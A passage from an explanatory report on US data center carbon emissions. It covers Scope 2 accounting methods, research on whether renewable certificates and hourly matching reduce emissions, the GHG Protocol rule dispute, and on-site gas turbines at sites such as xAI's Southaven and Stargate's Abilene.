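That is higher than the study's estimate, as expected, because it uses newer data and covers more buildings and some emissions in Canada and Mexico. It is also close to the rough figure of 38 million metric tons for all US hyperscale data centers, based on the International Energy Agency's electricity estimate. The figures are of the same order of magnitude, but the comparison is too rough to detect an error of 10% or 20% in the study.

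Carbon intensities allow a closer comparison, and both Microsoft's and Google's support the study's published figure over the higher one in its June preprint. Microsoft's location-based emissions in North America work out to 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the published 314 and far below the preprint's 545. Google Cloud's value for PJM is 343 grams, while the preprint gave 536. Microsoft's calculation isn't fully independent, since it uses the same federal power-plant database as the study. Google's intensities come from Electricity Maps.

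Microsoft also publishes electricity use by location for the data centers it owns. Those in and around Cheyenne, Wyoming, used 1.09 TWh in fiscal 2025. The June preprint's central estimate for all hyperscale facilities in Wyoming combined was 1.2 TWh. The two figures are consistent, though the estimate leaves only about 0.1 TWh for other operators in the state.

This is only one location. Microsoft also estimates electricity use from capacity where it lacks primary data, much as the Harvard-led team did. It doesn't list each site's capacity, which outsiders would need to test the study's facility-load coefficient.

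### Leased buildings and rented computing

Large cloud companies run much of their computing in buildings they lease. The data centers Microsoft owns used about 16 TWh in fiscal 2025, 43% of the electricity it reported. The other 21 TWh went to leased data centers, offices and a few small sites. Microsoft doesn't give a separate total for leased data centers, but offices probably used only a small part of the 21 TWh.

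Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft use "operational control" to decide which emissions to report as their own. Amazon defines this as having the authority to set and carry out operating policies at a site. Microsoft therefore includes leased data centers that it controls in its Scope 2 total. A landlord that decides it controls the same building could also count the same electricity in its own Scope 2 total.

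In leased buildings, Google counts emissions from its servers' electricity under Scope 2. In 2025 it counted emissions from the electricity used for cooling and other overhead at these sites under Scope 3, so its Scope 2 total excludes them. The Scope 3 category that includes them came to 555,000 metric tons.

Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers that run AI work in its data centers. Emissions from the electricity used for that work count toward Amazon's Scope 2 emissions. For the AI developers, they would be Scope 3 emissions from a service they buy. Adding a developer's full footprint to Amazon's would count emissions from the same electricity twice.

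Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* notes that Amazon doesn't report emissions for its cloud business separately, let alone for individual customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to publish annual Scope 2 totals comparable to those in the table above. Outsiders therefore can't say how much of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's 55 million metric tons came from training or running a particular developer's models.

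Oracle reports a Scope 2 total, but it excludes the hardware Oracle keeps in other companies' data centers. The AI developer xAI builds its own data centers, so emissions from the grid power they use would count under its own Scope 2.

### Outside criticism of the gap

In 2025 the Kairos Fellowship, a US advocacy group, criticized Google's emissions reporting using location-based figures. Google had reported a 12% fall in emissions from data center energy. According to Computer Weekly, Kairos researcher Ressel said the company had achieved this by "only reporting market-based emissions", using clean energy bought elsewhere to obscure the real total. Google rejected the criticism.

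Ressel was right that the 12% fall depended on the market-based method, but the rest of the argument goes too far. Google does report location-based emissions, and some of its clean power comes from the same grids as its data centers, as the Iowa scores show. The location-based total also depends on an accounting rule, so it isn't the "real" total either.

Location-based emissions are about 4 times market-based emissions at Microsoft, 5 times at Google and 6 times at Amazon. At Meta they are about 4,400 times as high, because its market-based total is only 1,358 metric tons.

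These ratios are a poor basis for ranking the companies' honesty, because buying more clean power raises a company's ratio whether it pays for new wind farms or buys cheap certificates from old ones. Microsoft's ratio fell from 38 to 4 in one year, mainly because it stopped using spot certificates, while its location-based emissions grew by 2 million metric tons.

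## Whether clean-energy purchases reduce emissions

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can document the renewable power they buy. Determining whether those purchases reduced emissions also requires knowing how much fuel power plants would have burned without the purchases. Neither the location-based nor the market-based method includes that comparison.

Researchers therefore use grid models to estimate the effect. In most models, buying certificates from existing plants does little to reduce emissions, but results differ for long-term contracts with new wind and solar farms.

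### Average and marginal emissions

Marginal emissions are the change in total emissions when someone adds or removes electricity demand or supply. They can differ greatly from the grid average.

Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts around the clock. Dams and nuclear plants supply 8,000 megawatts and can't produce any more. Gas plants supply the other 2,000 and emit 0.4 metric tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The region's electricity therefore averages 80 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which is very clean by US standards.

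A 36-megawatt data center opens there and uses 183,000 megawatt-hours a year. Only the gas plants can raise their output, so emissions rise by about 73,000 metric tons. The location-based method assigns the data center about 15,000 metric tons.

In a second region, coal plants run constantly at full power and supply 7,000 of the 10,000 megawatts, emitting 1 metric ton per megawatt-hour. The same kind of gas plants supply the rest. The same data center would have location-based emissions of about 150,000 metric tons there, but it would still add only 73,000, because gas plants would again meet the extra demand. A company that chose the cleaner region would report 90% lower emissions, even though its data center would add the same amount in either region.

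This is why Guidi and colleagues recommend marginal analysis, not their own averages, for decisions about where to build.

Crowded power lines can widen the gap further. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (Avila, He and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Meta employees, simulates a tiny grid with a 45-megawatt data center, a carbon-free plant and a fossil plant that emits 0.9 metric tons per megawatt-hour. The line from the carbon-free plant to the data center is full. Because electricity spreads across every available path, delivering one more megawatt without overloading that line requires running the fossil plant 2 megawatts higher and the carbon-free plant 1 megawatt lower. The marginal emissions rate is therefore 1.8 metric tons per megawatt-hour, twice the fossil plant's own rate and three times the grid average.

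### Which plants get built

These short-run examples all take the existing power plants as given. Over several years, steady new demand also changes which plants developers build and which ones owners close. If the data center in the first region led a developer to build a wind farm that covered 60% of the center's electricity use, the long-run increase in emissions would be about 29,000 metric tons instead of 73,000. If the data center kept an old coal plant open instead, the increase could be as high as 183,000 metric tons.

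Models that include construction still find that data centers cause large increases in emissions. MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use* reports that projected data center growth by 2030 would raise CO2 emissions by 58% in Texas, 24% in the western United States and 20% in the Mid-Atlantic, compared with no growth. The underlying paper, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), also tested what happens when data centers shift work to other hours. Shifting work made the grid cheaper to run but could raise emissions where renewables were scarce, partly because steadier demand suits coal plants.

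The same distinction applies to purchases. Suppose the owner of the data center in the first region buys 183,000 megawatt-hours of local wind power a year, and every extra megawatt-hour of wind replaces one from gas.

| What the owner buys | Market-based emissions (metric tons) | CO2 avoided by the purchase | Net effect of data center and purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from an existing wind farm that would have run anyway | 0 | 0 | +73,000 |
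| Output of a new wind farm that nobody else would have built | 0 | 73,000 | 0 |
| Output of a new wind farm that causes rivals to build half as much less | 0 | 37,000 | +37,000 |
| Output of a new wind farm that causes rivals to cancel an equal one | 0 | 0 | +73,000 |

Additionality means that a purchase brings about clean generation that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Only the second row of the table fully meets this definition. A contract for a new wind farm meets it only if the grid ends up with more total wind power than it would have had without the contract.

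### Certificates from existing plants

There is little reason to think that most unbundled certificates reduce emissions. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) describes a related problem, contract reshuffling, in which a tech company buys more power from a low-emission plant and one of that plant's earlier customers switches to a dirtier supplier. The company's attributed emissions fall, but every plant's output stays the same.

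Certificates could still help if buyers pushed the price high enough to make new wind farms worth building. That would require certificates to be scarce, and in much of the country they aren't. ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a question-and-answer document from a webinar, gives figures from a Princeton-led team's model of the western grid. In the model, state laws required certificates for about 34% of the region's electricity demand, while qualifying plants produced enough for 43%. A company can buy from that surplus without anyone building a new plant. The researchers hadn't tested this result in much depth, but they thought it would take a significant rise in clean-energy costs or in demand for certificates to use up the surplus.

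*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn and colleagues, 2022) examined 115 companies with targets meant to fit the Paris Agreement. The companies' combined Scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 seemed to be falling fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, but not without the reductions claimed through certificates.

This evidence is old, and the four big tech companies now rely much more on long-term contracts. But it supports Microsoft's 2025 decision to stop signing short-term deals for certificates from existing projects.

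### The Princeton result on annual matching

The best-known challenge to long-term contracts is *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a 2023 working paper by Xu, Ricks and colleagues in the Princeton-led group, later published in *Joule*. They used a model that chooses the cheapest set of power plants to meet demand in the western United States in 2030, and compared total emissions with and without corporate purchases.

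In the main cases, the participating buyers accounted for 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial electricity demand in either California or Wyoming and Colorado. Ten percent in California is about 19 TWh a year, a little under a quarter of what the 403 hyperscale facilities use. The purchases had to come from new plants in the buyer's own region, which is stricter than the current Scope 2 rules.

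Even so, annual matching had almost no effect on long-run emissions. Buyers in California mostly chose solar power, and buyers in Wyoming and Colorado chose wind, because those were the cheapest. The new solar farms lowered electricity prices in sunny hours, which made other solar farms less profitable. Independent developers therefore built fewer of them, and gas and coal plants ran about as much as before.

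The result depends on policy. Xu and colleagues also modeled a rule requiring the whole western grid to get 80% of its electricity from clean sources. Under that rule, annual matching became the cheapest way to cut additional CO2, though the total reduction was modest. A binding rule makes clean electricity scarce, so when a company claims some for itself, someone has to produce more.

Google funded the group's earlier report, which this paper updates, according to Axios' *The new frontier of corporate clean energy buys* (2021). Google had already committed to hourly matching, so the conclusion suited the company. But Xu and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the model.

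A better objection is that the model assumes a well-functioning market in which developers build whatever is profitable. In practice, developers need loans, and lenders often want a long contract with a reliable buyer first. If the rival project canceled in the model could never have found financing, the corporate contract reduced emissions by more than the model estimates. EPA (2025) acknowledges that research of this kind has found that broad classes of voluntary purchases have no impact, but argues that the models have important limitations. E3 (2024), a report by an energy consultancy, examined the same problem using data on real projects, because contract terms can significantly affect whether a project gets financing.

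The Princeton model also assumed the wind and solar tax credits of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress cut short in July 2025. A corporate contract may now reduce emissions more, because there are fewer subsidized projects for it to crowd out, but testing this would require running the model under current law.

### Hourly matching and its price

Hourly matching did much better in the Princeton model. A buyer that needs clean power on a still night, when more solar panels wouldn't help, has to pay for batteries, geothermal plants or something else that the market would otherwise have built less of, so gas plants run less. Princeton described hourly matching as the only strategy in the study that consistently lowered emissions across the system.

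*Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a theory paper, gives a precise definition of what annual matching leaves out. If ℓ is a company's electricity use in an hour and m is the clean power it has bought for that hour, the gap is:

W = average of (ℓ − m), counting only the hours when ℓ is larger than m

When purchases equal consumption over the year, the total shortfall in some hours equals the total surplus in others. Suppose a wind farm generates as much electricity in a year as the 36-megawatt data center uses, but supplies only 35% of that electricity in the hours when the data center needs it. The data center takes about 119,000 megawatt-hours from other plants during the year, and the wind farm sends the same amount to other customers.

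The paper counts the shortfall as fossil generation and concludes that emissions remain even with full annual matching. That is right for the data center's own supply, but total emissions also depend on what the surplus wind power replaces. If it replaces gas elsewhere, it avoids as much CO2 as the shortfall causes. If it arrives when the grid already has more wind power than it can use, it avoids no CO2, and the shortfall adds roughly 48,000 metric tons a year at the gas plants' emission rate.

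Other models support the Princeton group's finding that hourly matching reduces emissions. Riepin and Brown (2024), in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*, found that it contributed significantly to lower emissions even as grids became cleaner. Bistline, Blanford and colleagues (2025), in *System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, found that it could produce the largest cuts when companies bought from new, local plants. EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities, summarizes the same line of work in *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*. It says annual matching has "more limited effects" than hourly matching, a milder conclusion than the Princeton group's finding that the effect is near zero.

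Studies of hydrogen plants, which also use a lot of electricity, reach similar conclusions, with an exception. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review by Langer and colleagues, who found that annual matching can't guarantee lower emissions because buyers may take credit for plants that developers would have built anyway. It also cites Zeyen and colleagues, who found that monthly or annual matching could avoid large emissions increases on some grids, depending on how flexibly the hydrogen plant ran, though most data centers are less flexible than that.

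But hourly matching costs more. Xu and colleagues found that it could add more than $20 per megawatt-hour to a buyer's electricity costs, while annual matching added almost nothing. Bistline and colleagues estimated a national premium of $11 to $63 per megawatt-hour, depending on the scenario, and a regional premium of $1 to $130. For the 36-megawatt data center, a $20 premium is about $3.7 million a year, and the national range is $2 million to $11.5 million. If hourly matching avoided all 73,000 metric tons in the first region, a $20 premium would equal $50 per metric ton avoided.

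The last few percent of hourly matching are especially expensive. In the Princeton model, buyers in California could reach the lower hourly targets mostly with solar power and batteries, but needed long-duration storage or other new technologies as they approached 100%. The premium fell when more of these technologies were available.

These cost estimates may not hold in other years. The Princeton model used weather from a single year, 2012, and NYU's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* notes that most analyses of hourly matching have done something similar. Wind and sunshine vary a lot between years, so a portfolio that matches every hour in one year could fall short in the next.

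### Buying where the grid is dirtiest

Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have backed a different approach, usually called emissions matching or carbon matching. A company multiplies its electricity use by the marginal emission rate at the time and place of use, then buys enough clean power, from any location, to avoid the same amount of CO2.

The data center in the first region adds 73,000 metric tons of emissions a year. If its owner pays for wind power in a region where each extra megawatt-hour avoids 0.9 metric tons of emissions from coal, about 81,000 megawatt-hours would avoid the same amount. That is less than half the wind power the owner would need for an annual match, and none of it would have to be generated at night or during a lull.

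According to Xu and colleagues, a 2021 study by He and colleagues compared annual, hourly and emissions matching and found that emissions matching cut CO2 at the lowest cost per ton. But that study used fixed marginal emissions rates, so it couldn't show purchases crowding out other developers. When Xu and colleagues allowed the mix of power plants to change, emissions matching did no better than annual matching. Based on short-run rates, the purchased solar farms appeared to replace gas, but in the long run they mostly replaced other solar farms.

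Xu and colleagues made every company buy locally, though, so this isn't a fair test of buying in dirty regions. A wind farm on a coal-heavy grid could avoid a lot of CO2 if few developers are building there, but it may just displace another wind farm if developers are already rushing to build them. Short-run marginal emissions rates would look the same in both cases. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* compared hourly matching with purchases aimed at the most effective grids, and found that the effect of hourly matching depended on policy, region and available technology.

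Avila and colleagues at Meta argue for carbon matching and show that marginal emissions rates can be made to add up to a grid's real emissions. The accounting is awkward, however. In their example of a small grid that emits 27 metric tons an hour, the method assigns 81 tons to the data center and minus 54 to the power lines, and it isn't obvious who should be allowed to claim the power lines' credit.

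### The fight over the Scope 2 rules

Companies tend to buy what the accounting rules reward, so this research has become part of a dispute about the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The protocol's standards board voted 10 to 1 in July 2025 to seek public comment on a stricter market-based method, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026).

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes what the proposal would change:

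- Large companies would have to match their purchases to their electricity use hour by hour instead of over the whole year.
- The clean power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer. A Texas wind certificate would probably no longer count in Virginia.
- Electricity that a company hadn't matched would get the emission rate of the unclaimed power on its grid or, if nobody publishes one, a fossil-only rate. In PJM, that could mean roughly 536 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 322.

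The proposal would exempt most organizations from hourly matching and let those without hourly data use standard load profiles. Its clause protecting existing long-term contracts could also shield many of the tech companies' current purchases.

Google is the best-known corporate supporter of hourly matching. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), a Google blog post, describes how the company is expanding its use of hourly certificates. Google would have some difficulty with stricter rules, since 35% of its electricity in 2025 wasn't carbon-free by its own hourly measure.

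Amazon joined Apple, Schneider Electric and others in a letter asking the Protocol to make the hourly and delivery rules optional, as reported in *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting*. They argued that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy. Many respondents to the consultation shared this worry, because a company that can't afford to match every hour might buy less clean power, or none. Some also argued that the market-based method records what a company buys rather than what it uses, so the power needs no physical link to the buyer.

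Supporters replied that a claim to *use* clean electricity should bear some relation to when and where the company used it. They also said that matching by hour and location would help ensure that corporate money pays for new clean capacity, and that hourly matching is practical because companies in a growing number of markets already do it.

The fear of losing buyers is reasonable, but the Princeton result weakens it, because losing some annual purchases would do little harm to the climate if those purchases barely reduce emissions. The loss could still be serious if the Princeton model underestimates how much developers depend on contracts. The dispute over the rules therefore depends largely on the same disagreement about what a contract for a new wind farm achieves.

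The proposal also didn't require the clean power to come from new plants. Nuclear plants supply a third of PJM's electricity, and their output is steady, much like a data center's demand. A company could buy certificates from an existing reactor and match its electricity use in almost every hour on the same grid without changing how any plant runs. Some respondents asked for a rule favoring newer projects for this reason. The Princeton model required hourly purchases to come from new plants, so its results are not good evidence that the Protocol's weaker version would cut emissions.

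Responses to the GHG Protocol's hourly matching proposal were mostly negative. Nearly 1,100 responses came from 56 countries, and companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favored hourly matching. *Hourly Matching* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) reports that 70% expressed low or no support. The responses show that the proposal was unpopular with those who would have to comply with it, but they aren't evidence about its effect on emissions. Nonprofits and academics were split too.

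The standards board changed course in July 2026, when a supermajority in an informal poll backed developing two separate market-based figures, according to minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would follow the theory that purchases should match electricity use in time and place and come from new plants. The other would keep annual matching with loose or no geographic limits, to attract as many buyers as possible. The two figures would support different claims, and the board hasn't decided whether companies would have to report both.

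That would make corporate claims easier to interpret, but neither figure would directly measure avoided emissions. The Protocol is developing a separate "impact" statement that could. WattTime co-founder Gavin McCormick told Trellis that the debate had overlooked a third option, purchases that are cheaper than hourly matching and do more for the climate.

As of late 2026, the 2015 rules still apply. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that a second consultation would follow later that year and a final standard in 2027. Nellissery and Todea wrote in August that they didn't expect the next consultation until the second quarter of 2027, so the 2027 date for the final standard looks optimistic.

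The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now in its new standard. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that it will still require major electricity users to disclose how closely their purchases match their use hour by hour. These disclosures could put pressure on "100% renewable" claims before the Protocol finishes its revision.

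The uncertainty may already be affecting purchases. Trellis reports that fewer companies have signed wind and solar contracts in 2026. John Powers, formerly of Schneider Electric, attributed the decline partly to unclear rules and partly to higher prices, which data center demand has helped push up.

### Which purchases the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for buying clean power from new, local plants and matching it to the buyer's use hour by hour. In the Princeton, Berlin and EPRI models, hourly matching can cut emissions, though at very different costs. It probably works best where the buyer has to pay for storage or for plants that can run in any weather, because developers are least likely to build those without such a buyer.

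Contracts for new nuclear or geothermal plants have a similar advantage. *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) scored ways of powering a US data center by how much they speed up or slow down the shift to clean energy. Scores ran up to 10, with an ordinary grid connection at 0. Nuclear or geothermal contracts scored 7.1, wind or solar contracts 4.7, and unbundled certificates 0.2. The Blue Horizons Foundation funded the report through a grant, and a California teachers' pension fund and the investment firm Generate Capital supported the scoring system's early development.

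A purchase can also add clean power if it restarts a closed reactor or saves one that would otherwise have closed, but not if the reactor was going to keep running anyway.

The low score for unbundled certificates fits the Princeton findings, but the 4.7 for wind and solar contracts doesn't. The scores combine the size of the opportunity with the emissions cut per dollar of investment, so they can't be converted into tons of emissions avoided by a particular contract. McClintock and colleagues treat wind and solar contracts as reliable, near-term gains, while Xu and colleagues find that these contracts mostly replace projects somebody else would have built.

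Both could be right about different projects. A wind or solar contract is most likely to cut emissions when the developer couldn't have borrowed the money without it, when few rivals want to build on the same grid, or when a binding clean-energy rule makes certificates scarce. It is least likely to help in a place like the modeled California, where solar farms are already profitable and each new one reduces the profit of the next. A company that wants credit for such a contract should be able to show which of these situations applied, and its annual matching percentage doesn't show that.

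## On-site gas plants and new fossil generation that grid averages miss

The Harvard-led study covers data centers up to April 2025 and matches them with the power plants of 2023. Since then, developers have begun building gas plants at data centers, and utilities have planned new gas plants to serve them. A regional average misses most of the on-site plants. It includes the utility plants only after a delay, and spreads their emissions over every customer in the region.

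On-site power was still rare during the study period. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the energy-data firm Cleanview, Thomas found that developers had announced 92% of this capacity since the start of 2025. Leaving out on-site power therefore probably changes the published figure of 25.7 million metric tons only a little, but it matters a lot to anyone who uses that figure to describe 2026 or 2027.

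### Why developers build their own plants

A large data center can wait years for a grid connection, because the utility must study the new load and often build lines and substations. Thomas puts the wait in northern Virginia at up to seven years. In Ohio, the utility AEP signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection had requested about 226 gigawatts (GW) by November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024.

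Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so a three-year delay to a 100-megawatt site would cost at least $3 billion in revenue. By comparison, running the site on a gas plant with 35% efficiency instead of 50% would add only about $10 million a year to the fuel bill, at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units.

### The equipment and its carbon intensity

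A utility that wants gas power around the clock usually buys a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. But some buyers now have to wait until the early 2030s for the large turbines these plants need. Only one of the on-site projects Thomas reviewed would use them.

The others mostly use smaller machines, such as aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines) and reciprocating engines (piston engines like those in trucks). General Electric's energy company says it can install one of its 35-megawatt trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment.

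These machines usually emit more CO2 per kilowatt-hour because they waste more heat. Burning natural gas releases about 180 grams of CO2 for each kilowatt-hour of heat. A plant that converts half of that heat to electricity emits about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour generated, and one that converts 35% emits about 515. The study's average for grid power is 314 grams, which is lower than either because it includes nuclear plants, dams, and wind and solar farms.

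Less efficient equipment is especially common in data center projects. The research group Global Energy Monitor found that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centers, but only 17% of other gas proposals worldwide (Martos, 2026).

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. According to Thomas, they emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide, a local air pollutant, than turbines do. But they still release CO2 when they run on natural gas.

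### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI brought mobile gas generators to its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. The site ran on more than 30 turbines for over a year before it got an air permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators decided that turbines on trailers needed no permit for their first year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The US Environmental Protection Agency revised its policy in January 2026 to clarify that portable turbines need permits.

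By July 2026 the regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the plant's capacity that month was about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of the largest power plants in the state. By then Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI.

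Mississippi approved a separate permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines. Oil and Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) reports that the plant would have a capacity of 1,240 megawatts and could emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If those are short tons, that is about 5.4 million metric tons, or a fifth of the Harvard-led study's total for all 403 facilities. Running at full power all year, the plant would generate 10.9 TWh, so it would emit at least 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The emissions figure in a permit application is a maximum, so the plant will probably emit less in total, but running it less wouldn't lower its emissions per kilowatt-hour.

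The permanent plant has so far kept its permit, which the state permit board upheld after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company has agreed to remove the temporary turbines, but said in July that this would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

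The civil rights group NAACP sued over the unpermitted turbines in April, and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that the federal court has let the case proceed. Musk has announced two more data centers for the Southaven site.

### Stargate in Abilene and New Mexico

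Stargate is a data center program led by OpenAI, Oracle and their partners. In January 2026, Crusoe finished installing 10 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 360 MW at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. Thomas reports plans for about 1 GW. The turbines allow model training to start before the site's full grid connection is ready, and can become backup afterward.

Abilene's emissions will depend heavily on when that switch happens. A turbine that runs for 100 hours a year as backup emits about 1% as much as one that runs all year. If the grid connection is late, or if OpenAI wants gas power in addition to grid power, the "temporary" gas could supply the site for a long time.

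Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, is further behind. Its developers replaced a plan for gas turbines with up to 2.45 GW of gas-fed fuel cells, partly because of local opposition. The state then blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the fuel. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court lifted a stay on the project's air permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*), but Thomas doubts that the whole site can open in 2027.

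### Who reports the emissions

A tech company that runs its own gas turbines can't use renewable energy certificates to reduce its Scope 1 emissions, because the certificates apply only to purchased electricity.

If another firm runs the turbines and sells the power to the data center, the CO2 is Scope 1 for that firm and Scope 2 for the tech company. Most of these tech companies assign emissions by operational control, so a company that leases turbines but runs them itself still reports their CO2 as Scope 1.

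The 36-megawatt data center from earlier sections uses 183,000 megawatt-hours a year. If on-site gas engines that emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour supplied all of that electricity, they would emit 91,500 metric tons a year. The table compares this case with one in which a utility runs the same engines on PJM's grid, with the same emissions. In both cases, the tech company buys enough certificates to match all its electricity use.

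| Who runs the engines | Tech company's Scope 1 (metric tons) | Location-based Scope 2 | Market-based Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tech company | 91,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Another firm, through a private line | 0 | 91,500 | 0, if the certificates qualify |
| A utility, through PJM's grid | 0 | 59,000 | 0 |

The condition in the second row may not be met. Certificates have to come from the same market as the electricity use, and it is debatable whether a gas plant with no grid connection is in the same market as a distant wind farm.

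The pipeline company Williams is building 400 megawatts of gas power for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. It is building another 350 megawatts in Bowling Green, Ohio, under a 10-year service agreement. If these plants ran at half capacity and emitted 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, their carbon emissions would total about 1.6 million metric tons a year. Meta could still report market-based emissions close to its 2024 total of 1,358 metric tons if Williams has operational control and Meta's certificates qualify.

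### New utility plants and old coal plants

Meta's largest gas project uses the public grid. Entergy, the local utility, is building gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. State regulators approved the first three, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, in August 2025. At 80% of capacity, these three would emit almost 6 million metric tons of CO2 a year, even though they are efficient combined-cycle plants.

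One of the plants is already over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*). Entergy wants to build seven more for Meta. The state's Public Service Commission plans to vote on them on December 16, 2026, but opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote. They say the commission adopted its fast-track approval process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

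The plants may well outlast Meta's need for them. An Entergy executive acknowledged in October that some would not be paid off by the end of Meta's 20-year agreement (Harress 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The dispute over this is mainly about electricity bills, but a utility also has a strong reason to keep running a plant it hasn't paid off.

The error from applying a grid average to a plant like this depends on the plant's fuel. In a hypothetical region, generators produce 100 TWh a year with emissions of 322 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly PJM's average. A group of data centers then adds 10 TWh of demand.

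| What supplies the extra 10 TWh | Emissions added (million metric tons) | Assigned using old plant data | Assigned using updated plant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new combined-cycle gas plant | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| A coal plant that would otherwise have closed | 10.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The grid average is off by only about 10% for efficient gas, but for coal it misses more than 60% of the added emissions, even with up-to-date data, because it attributes most of them to the region's other customers.

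This makes delayed coal closures important, but they are hard to attribute to data centers. Utilities and regulators usually justify a delay by pointing to total demand or the risk of blackouts. In May 2025, for example, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Energy Department ordered it to stay open, citing a possible power shortage across the Midwest. Data centers contribute to such shortages, but so do factories, air conditioning and the closure of other plants. Any national total for coal plants kept open by data centers would depend mostly on how its compilers divided responsibility among these causes.

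The amounts could be large, though. A single 1,000-megawatt coal plant running at 60% of capacity emits about 5.5 million metric tons a year.

### How much gas power is planned, and how much exists

Global Energy Monitor has the broadest count of gas plants for data centers. Martos found 189 GW in development in the United States by mid-2026, out of 378 GW for all US gas projects. The data center figure had nearly doubled in six months, but only 16.9 GW was under construction.

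The 189 GW that Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) describes as on-site power also includes off-site plants that mainly serve data centers. The whole US pipeline grew by 50% in six months, rather than doubling as Axios writes. Only the data center part roughly doubled.

Thomas counted only data centers with their own power and found 59 sites planning about 90 GW. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports about 114 GW of on-site gas worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States.

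| Count | Total planned (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Operating (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martos, US gas plants mainly for data centers, mid-2026 | 189 | 16.9 | Not included |
| Thomas, US data centers with their own power, mid-2026 | About 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Bloomberg Government, on-site gas worldwide, March 2026 | About 114 | About 7.5 | 2 |

The construction figures differ so much partly because the counts cover different plants and partly because analysts disagree about when construction starts. Some data centers in Thomas's count are well under way but have no power equipment visible in satellite images.

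The 2 GW operating in mid-2026 would emit about 4.4 million metric tons a year if it ran at half capacity and emitted 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The 2 GW figure is a little out of date, since the Southaven plant alone reached 1.775 GW in July. Thomas expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

Much of the rest may never be built. Nearly a quarter of the data center projects in Martos's count have no start year, and more than half have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have reached operation, according to an estimate by Thomas quoted in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would reach operation.

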